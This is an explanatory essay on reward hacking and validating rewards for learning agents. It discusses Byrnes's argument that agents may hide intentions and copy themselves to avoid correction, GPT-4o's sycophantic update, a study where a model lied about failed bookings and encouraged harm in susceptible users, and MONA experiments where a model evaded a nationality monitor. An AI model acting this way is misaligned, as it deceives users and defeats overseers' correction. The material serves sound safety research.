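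Byrnes's most important objection is that a capable agent wouldn't let people correct its reward. Developers today train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time and to produce impressive, profitable agents. But an agent that is good enough at planning will plan around correction, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions, gather resources and copy itself to other computers before anyone intervened. Shorter-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but the agent would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want it to have.

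### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter on the post objected that human feedback would fix examples like the paint shaker. Early in training, an agent would be too weak to force people into giving good ratings, so its attempts would earn bad ones and it would learn not to try. The commenter thought it more likely that the agent would learn to value some complicated stand-in for the reward, which would lead it badly astray in unfamiliar situations. As a better example of reward hacking, the commenter suggested an agent that earns approval with a convincing research proposal it doesn't expect to succeed. Byrnes answered that a capable learner isn't limited by what it learns early, just as a chess program first learns that losing its queen is bad and later discovers positions where sacrificing the queen wins.

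Another commenter suggested that reward hacking might hold back AI capabilities until someone solved it, because agents that fake their results would stop improving. Byrnes disagreed. He said people could press a reward button only when they are sure they won't regret it, for instance after the money an agent earned has been in the bank for a while and they have checked where it came from. They could also have a way to undo the training if they later regretted pressing the button. The commenter replied that so much human checking would remove most of the value of automation. Byrnes thought checking could be easy, since people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

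The button is very close to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded human reward, because the person judges after seeing the consequences. Byrnes accepts that the button would work for many commercial tasks until the agent can seize it. He doesn't think it would work for research on AI safety, where experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are right and an agent could earn its reward by being persuasive.

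A commenter offered a third reply on Silver's behalf, that developers will have time to fix these problems before agents can do irreversible damage. Others suggested limiting what agents can do and resetting their memories. Byrnes objects that this would pit people against increasingly capable opponents. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, but says nobody has a plan for finding it.

Even an agent that understands its own reward won't necessarily tamper with it. Byrnes explains that such agents tend to value whatever has usually come just before a reward, which for the fitness agent might be the user going for a walk. The agent could therefore assign a low value to shaking the tracker, much as people who understand how addictive drugs work can still decline to take them. This protection would last only until the agent tried shaking the tracker and succeeded, because continual learning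 would then raise the value of doing it again.

Much of the dispute depends on what future agents will be like. Byrnes assumes that nearly all of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. He is less worried about today's language models, because they acquire many human habits from the text they imitate. But his assumption does fit the system that Silver's company is building. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which announces their firm's investment, that this system will have no pre-training.

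The two sides also disagree about timing. If agents can plan around correction before people have learned to detect such planning, Byrnes is right that the repair fails when it matters most. If agents make clumsy attempts at deception first, developers will have a chance to study them, although Byrnes fears that developers would only train away the visible signs. No experiment on current models can settle this. Agents don't need to be that powerful to learn to influence satisfaction reports, and there is already evidence that they will.

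### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI combined it with several other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated the ratings from the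 other changes, so the episode is only suggestive evidence about thumbs-up data.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. But the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. It measured success in much the same way as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a flaw in that reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

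OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version on Monday. User feedback helped alert the company, which supports Silver's view that people notice when something goes wrong. But the reward wasn't self-correcting, because staff had to interpret the complaints, overrule the favourable ratings and replace the model, which had no way to resist being replaced.

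OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery only if users eventually tire of it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had tested a stronger form of the problem the year before. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. Other language models simulated the users.

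| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking travel | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience soon after making it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users made it |
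| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed it too.

The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to give them. A more informative result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could do this even when the users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

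A company that watched average ratings would be unlikely to notice that its model had begun encouraging susceptible users instead of giving them honest advice. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, most users rate the model at 0.8, and the susceptible 2% give 0.4 for honest advice and 0.9 for encouragement. If the model starts to encourage the 2%, its average rating rises from 0.792 to 0.802, which looks like a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model's scores on those tests were no different after training with 2% susceptible users.

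Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it judged harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught fewer of these conversations because the harm was less obvious.

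All the users in the study were simulated, and most conversations were only one or two turns long. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and didn't increase the harm much. The study is good evidence that ratings can teach a model to exploit particular users, but it doesn't test Byrnes's claim that agents will plan far ahead to avoid correction.

Silver and Sutton's scheme could make such targeting easier, because it would adapt the reward to each user. A person who responded well to flattery would train their own assistant to flatter them. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to get worse when each user has a separately trained model.

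The preference for agreement doesn't seem to be limited to a few unusual users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also describes a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. Training on human ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy, since researchers disagree about whether models are already sycophantic before that stage.

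### Which harms users can correct

User feedback works best when the harm comes soon and the user can tell that the agent caused it. A recipe that tastes bad or a workout that leaves someone exhausted will get a poor rating, and the agent can recommend something else the next day, with little harm done. The bi-level reward is a sensible correction for problems like these.

Hidden harms take longer to correct, but asking users for ratings later can help. Suppose a travel agent's honest report of a failed booking earns a rating of 0.3 straight after the conversation, while a lie earns 0.9. After the travel date, honesty earns 0.6, because the user had time to rebook, and the lie earns 0. Lying therefore raises an early rating by 0.6 and lowers a late one by the same amount, so honesty earns the higher average once more than half of the ratings are late. If the company can follow up with only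 one user in ten, it has to give each late rating more than nine times the weight of an early one for honesty to come out ahead.

Waiting is much less practical when the harm takes years. If an agent talks a user into smoking, the user might enjoy it for decades before becoming ill. By then the agent would have given the same advice to many others, and the user might not connect the illness with the conversation.

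Feedback can also improve because unhappy users leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' accounts of noticing sycophancy. Some of these users had stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Suppose 70 of an assistant's 100 users like being flattered and rate it 4 out of 5, while 30 dislike it and rate it 2. The average is 3.4. If 20 of the 30 leave, the average rises to 3.75, although the assistant hasn't changed. Clinical researchers guard against this problem by trying to follow everyone enrolled in a trial, including patients who stop taking the drug. A company could similarly survey users who have left.

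Harms that users enjoy are the hardest to correct, because the user may never complain. One person in the same study described noticing the manipulation and starting to accept it "out of loneliness". A late rating from that person might be as favourable as an early one. The company would need evidence that comes from someone the agent can't influence and doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the agent. For a fitness programme, a yearly test at an independent clinic might be enough. It would be much harder to measure whether two years of constant agreement from an agent had damaged someone's judgement or friendships.

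## Validating a reward for an agent that keeps changing

A drug stays the same after its trial ends, but a software company may change its product every week. Each time, it has to decide whether an early measure is good enough evidence to release the change. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify applies the medical method of validation across many trials to this decision for products built on language models.

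### Product changes as trials

Software companies usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives the change to a random half of their users. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12% of the company's A/B tests end with the release of an improvement. According to Spotify's *Confidence blog*, the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after its monitoring detects that something got worse. Because A/B tests are slow, many teams also run an offline test, or "eval", in which a language model grades the product's answers to a set of tasks.

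Schultzberg asks when a team can rely on the offline test and skip the A/B test. The main example is an AI agent that answers customers' support requests. The offline score is the share of sample replies that resolve the request correctly. The online result is the share of real customers whose problem is solved without being transferred to human staff or contacting support again within seven days. Each change to the agent corresponds to a trial. $\Delta S$ is the change's effect on the offline score, and $\Delta T$ is its effect on the online result.

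Teams usually validate an offline test by checking whether its grades agree with people's. That agreement doesn't show whether a change that raises the score also helps customers. Schultzberg proves that even meeting the Prentice criterion isn't enough. If the score captures the whole effect of every change, the criterion can hold within every A/B test even though a higher score helps customers after some changes and harms them after others. A team then can't tell from a rise in the score whether the next change will help.

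The team therefore needs a record of past changes for which it measured both effects. The method assumes that the past changes and the next one come from the same class, as if drawn at random from one population. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. Combining two classes can create a relationship between the effects that exists in neither class. Suppose new prompts lower both measures by 3 points on average and new models raise both by 3, but the two effects are unrelated within each class. If each effect has a variance of 1 within each class, the combined record has an $R^2$ of 0.81.

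### Correcting for noise

Both effects in the record are estimates, and noise in either one hides part of the relationship. In the support example, the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so 0.8 of the observed variation is real. The true effects on the online result have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds the same again, so 0.5 is real. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the record shows

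$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

A team that didn't know about the noise might give up on a useful score. Subtracting the known noise from each variance before calculating $R^2$ corrects for this. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true $R^2$ of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimates averaged 0.13 and the corrected ones 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still off by about 0.17.

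The correction can also make a score look too good. If the team measures the score and the online result on the same conversations, chance affects both measurements, and their errors can be correlated. An error correlation of 0.3 makes a true $R^2$ of 0.60 look like 0.86.

### Ship, test or kill

From the corrected relationship, the team can calculate the chance that a change with a given score doesn't help customers. It then chooses the risk it will accept. With a limit of 10%, it releases ("ships") a change if that chance is 10% or less, and drops ("kills") it if the chance that it helps is 10% or less. All other changes go to an A/B test. The cut-off for release is a surrogate threshold effect, as in medicine. In the support example, a score gain of $x$ points predicts an effect on the online result of

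$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around that prediction.

| Change in offline score | Predicted effect on online result | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.02 | −0.28 | 90% | Kill at this score or lower |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 41% | A/B test |
| 2.94 | 0.28 | 10% | Ship at this score or higher |
| 5.00 | 0.47 | 1.5% | Ship |

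Under this rule the team decides 20% of its changes without an A/B test, shipping 14% and rejecting 6%, and tests the other 80%. About 5% of the shipped changes don't help, which is below the limit because many are well above the threshold. Schultzberg warns that this share moves closer to the limit if teams keep revising each change until it just passes, because the shipped changes then cluster at the threshold.

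The team also has to estimate the relationship between score and result from a limited record of past changes. With a 5% limit on unhelpful releases and 100 past changes, the true rate exceeded the limit in 20% of simulated records. With 400 past changes, it did so in 6%. A hidden mixture of classes is a bigger problem. When a fifth of the changes came from a group with a weaker link between score and result, 26% of releases were unhelpful, despite a 10% limit and a roughly correct estimate of $R^2$.

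### A judge that is less accurate on one version

The language model that grades the answers also makes mistakes. If it is equally accurate on the old and new versions, the measured effect shrinks but keeps its sign. If it is less accurate on one of them, the sign can reverse. For example, a small improvement could look like a decline if the grader marks a slightly smaller share of the new version's good answers as good, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

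| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 63% | 65% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 87% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 5% | 5% |
| Measured score | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25. Having the judge grade more answers only makes the wrong figure more precise. The team needs people to grade a sample from both versions so that it can estimate the judge's accuracy on each.

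### Random audits

A team that uses the rule stops collecting the data that could show the rule has failed. It runs A/B tests only on changes between the two thresholds, so it never learns how the changes it shipped without a test turned out. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining data can detect a failure that affects only those untested changes.

In a simulation of reward hacking, raising the true score by more than 2 points reduced the benefit to customers from the seventh period on. The simulated team considered 150 changes in each period and shipped about 19. About six of those were harmful, a rate of 31% instead of the promised 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

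The remedy is an audit experiment, an A/B test of a change that the team would otherwise ship without a test. The team has to choose these changes at random so that they represent everything it ships. When the team audited 40% of changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically 3.5 periods, or roughly 27 audited changes, after the problem began. An audit needn't delay a release, because most users can have the new version while a small control group keeps the old one.

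### A test on headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole method on data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of A/B tests on its headlines. The analysis used 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online result was the share of readers who clicked.

Noise wasn't the main problem, since 93% of the variation in effects on ratings and 74% in effects on clicks was real. But the corrected $R^2$ was only 0.023. A headline would have had to improve its rating by 134 points on a scale from 0 to 100 to ship without a test, so under the rule every change needed an A/B test.

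That was the safe decision, but the result is weak evidence about offline tests in general. The judge rewarded headlines that gave the point away, but people often click to find out what a headline leaves out. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports a better-matched test on the same archive, where the model predicted click rates directly. The raw predictions recovered 39% of the real effect, and a flexible statistical correction brought the estimate within sampling error of the real effect. Spotify warns that nobody can verify such a correction for a new kind of treatment, and that it may become invalid within six months.

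### Why validation expires during training

Schultzberg's method is for changes that people design. The following paragraphs extend it to an agent in training. This extension is a proposal based on reasoning from these results, and no experiment supports it.

Selecting a policy for its high reward doesn't by itself invalidate the rule. If a team drew 50 changes from the tested class and picked the one with the highest score, the calculated risk at that score would still be correct. But training can produce policies outside the tested class, so each round of training may weaken the evidence from earlier versions.

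Making each update small doesn't solve this, because 20 small updates can add up to a large one. The company has to measure the change from the last policy whose true endpoint it knows, even if it has released many updates since.

### A procedure for a sales agent

Suppose a phone company trains an AI agent to sell upgrades to its subscribers. The agent gets a reward when a customer upgrades within a week of their conversation, and 10% of customers do. The true endpoint is whether the customer is still a subscriber six months later, and 80% are. An agent that finds people who need a bigger plan will probably keep them as customers, while one that pressures people into plans they regret may lose them.

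1. **Measure retention in randomised groups.** The company builds 100 versions of the agent that differ in how often they offer discounts, mention deadlines or propose long contracts. It compares each with the current agent on randomly chosen customers. It counts everyone in each group, including people who didn't upgrade, because the agent influences who does. It takes the upgrade rate from half of each group and retention from the other half, so that the same luck doesn't affect both. One version wouldn't be enough. As Margueritte and colleagues point out, almost any measure that a treatment changes can be rescaled to match its average effect on the true outcome.
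2. **Estimate the threshold effect.** Suppose the corrected $R^2$ is 0.6. The true effects on the upgrade rate average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those on retention average zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the company accepts a 10% risk that an update doesn't improve retention, the threshold is a rise of 2.3 points in the upgrade rate.
3. **Stay within the tested range.** If no tested version raised the upgrade rate by more than 4 points, the company doesn't release one that does until it has measured retention. It also holds back any version that uses a tactic much more often than the tested versions did, whatever its reward.
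4. **Re-test every release.** A random group of customers keeps the last tested version for six months. If retention holds up among the others, the new version becomes the starting point for further changes. Auditing only some releases wouldn't work here, because a company with one release a month would need years to collect 27 audits.
5. **Keep some outcomes out of the reward.** Once retention is part of the reward, the agent can raise it by making it hard to cancel. The company should therefore leave it out, and also track complaints and an independent survey that asks customers whether they understood what they bought.

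The second and third steps give these decisions:

| Change in upgrade rate since the last tested version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Rise of more than 4 points | Measure retention before release |
| Rise of 2.3 to 4 points | Release, with a control group |
| Between a fall of 1.3 points and a rise of 2.3 | Measure retention before release |
| Fall of more than 1.3 points | Discard |

The upper limit is the main difference from Schultzberg's rule, under which a larger gain is always safer. When training produces a gain larger than any in the tests, the gain is more likely to come from a new way of exploiting the reward.

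Using retention to accept or reject versions is also a form of selection, so a harmful version could eventually pass by luck. But a few decisions a year create much less selection pressure than a reward after every conversation.

### What the procedure costs

If each version has 20,000 customers and its control group has another 20,000, the first step needs 4 million people. The standard error for each effect on retention would be about 0.6 points. Comparing all the versions with one control group of 200,000 would reduce the total to 2.2 million, but any chance error in that group would shift every estimate in the same direction. A national phone company may have that many subscribers, but most businesses don't.

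Later tests need fewer customers. The company needs about 50,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one percentage point in retention at the usual 5% significance level, and about 200,000 to detect a fall of half a point.

The company can test all 100 versions at once, so the first validation takes a little over six months. After that, it can establish a new starting point at most twice a year, while a company that looked only at the reward could release 26 weekly updates every six months. The slowness of real outcomes, which Silver and Sutton call a natural brake, delays this company's updates only if it chooses to wait for those outcomes.

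Testing also harms some customers. If one version lowers retention by 2 percentage points, an extra 400 of its 20,000 customers leave. The company shouldn't test tactics that it already knows are dishonest. Without a test, it has no evidence of how those tactics affect retention, so it needs to ban them separately.

### MONA: rewarding steps by forecast

Another approach avoids waiting for the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step an agent takes according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers work at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r_t$ and the overseer's approval $a_t$:

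$$r_t + a_t$$

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps. Suppose the phone company's agent persuades customers to turn off their data-usage alerts, then sells them a bigger plan once they have run up extra charges. Ordinary training gives the first step credit for the later sale. Under MONA, that step earns a reward only if the overseer thinks turning off alerts is a good idea. The agent gains nothing from starting the scheme, so the overseer doesn't have to detect it.

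Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for a test depended on whether it was correct, not on how much of the task it covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to start as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting rather artificial.

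In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant doubtfully. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

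The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole under a camera. If it blocked the camera with a box, it could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed released results in which a neural network with ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the network never did this, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

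Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The agent still never blocked the camera, but it completed the task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for about 1,500 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent this poor at pushing boxes has little chance to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as a false claim that persuades both the customer and the overseer. The agent can also gain approval by misleading the overseer about a step. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

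### Forecasts and consequences

MONA's overseer rates each step without seeing its results, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues found that this was necessary. In one version of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to sway that model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and used it as the approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

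Silver and Sutton's objection therefore applies, and Farquhar and colleagues largely accept it. Their example is a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Because the reward in Go is the goal itself, ruling out a baffling move that wins is a real loss of performance. But a baffling sales tactic that raises the upgrade rate may be a discovery or a way of exploiting customers. When the reward is a doubtful surrogate like this, limiting the agent to what an overseer would approve is a useful protection.

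How much an agent can learn from approval also depends on how well the overseer predicts consequences. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 1,255 attempts by AI agents to write a test for a software bug. About 17% of the attempts produced a test that later recognised the correct repair, but the judges rated the work without seeing this result. Ratings from the four smaller judges added no clear information beyond whether the test ran and what it had cost to produce. The largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, added a little, and had a 73% chance of rating a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 50% for guessing. Yan and colleagues used small models and asked them to rate quality rather than predict the outcome, so a better overseer might do much better.

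Even an expert overseer can make the same mistake as everyone else. MONA wouldn't have prevented the deaths from the heart drugs in CAST, because many specialists would have approved of prescribing them.

The phone company could therefore use both methods. It could train the agent day to day on an overseer's approval, and use the six-month retention tests to check the overseer's forecasts. If customers who heard about deadlines left more often, the overseer would stop approving of deadlines. This lets some information about outcomes back into the reward, so the loan result is a reason for caution. But people would interpret a few test results a year, which gives the agent far less opportunity to exploit them than a reward for every sale. To find tactics that the overseer underrates, the company could take some that look harmless but that the overseer doubts, try them on a small random group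 of customers, and adopt those that improve retention.
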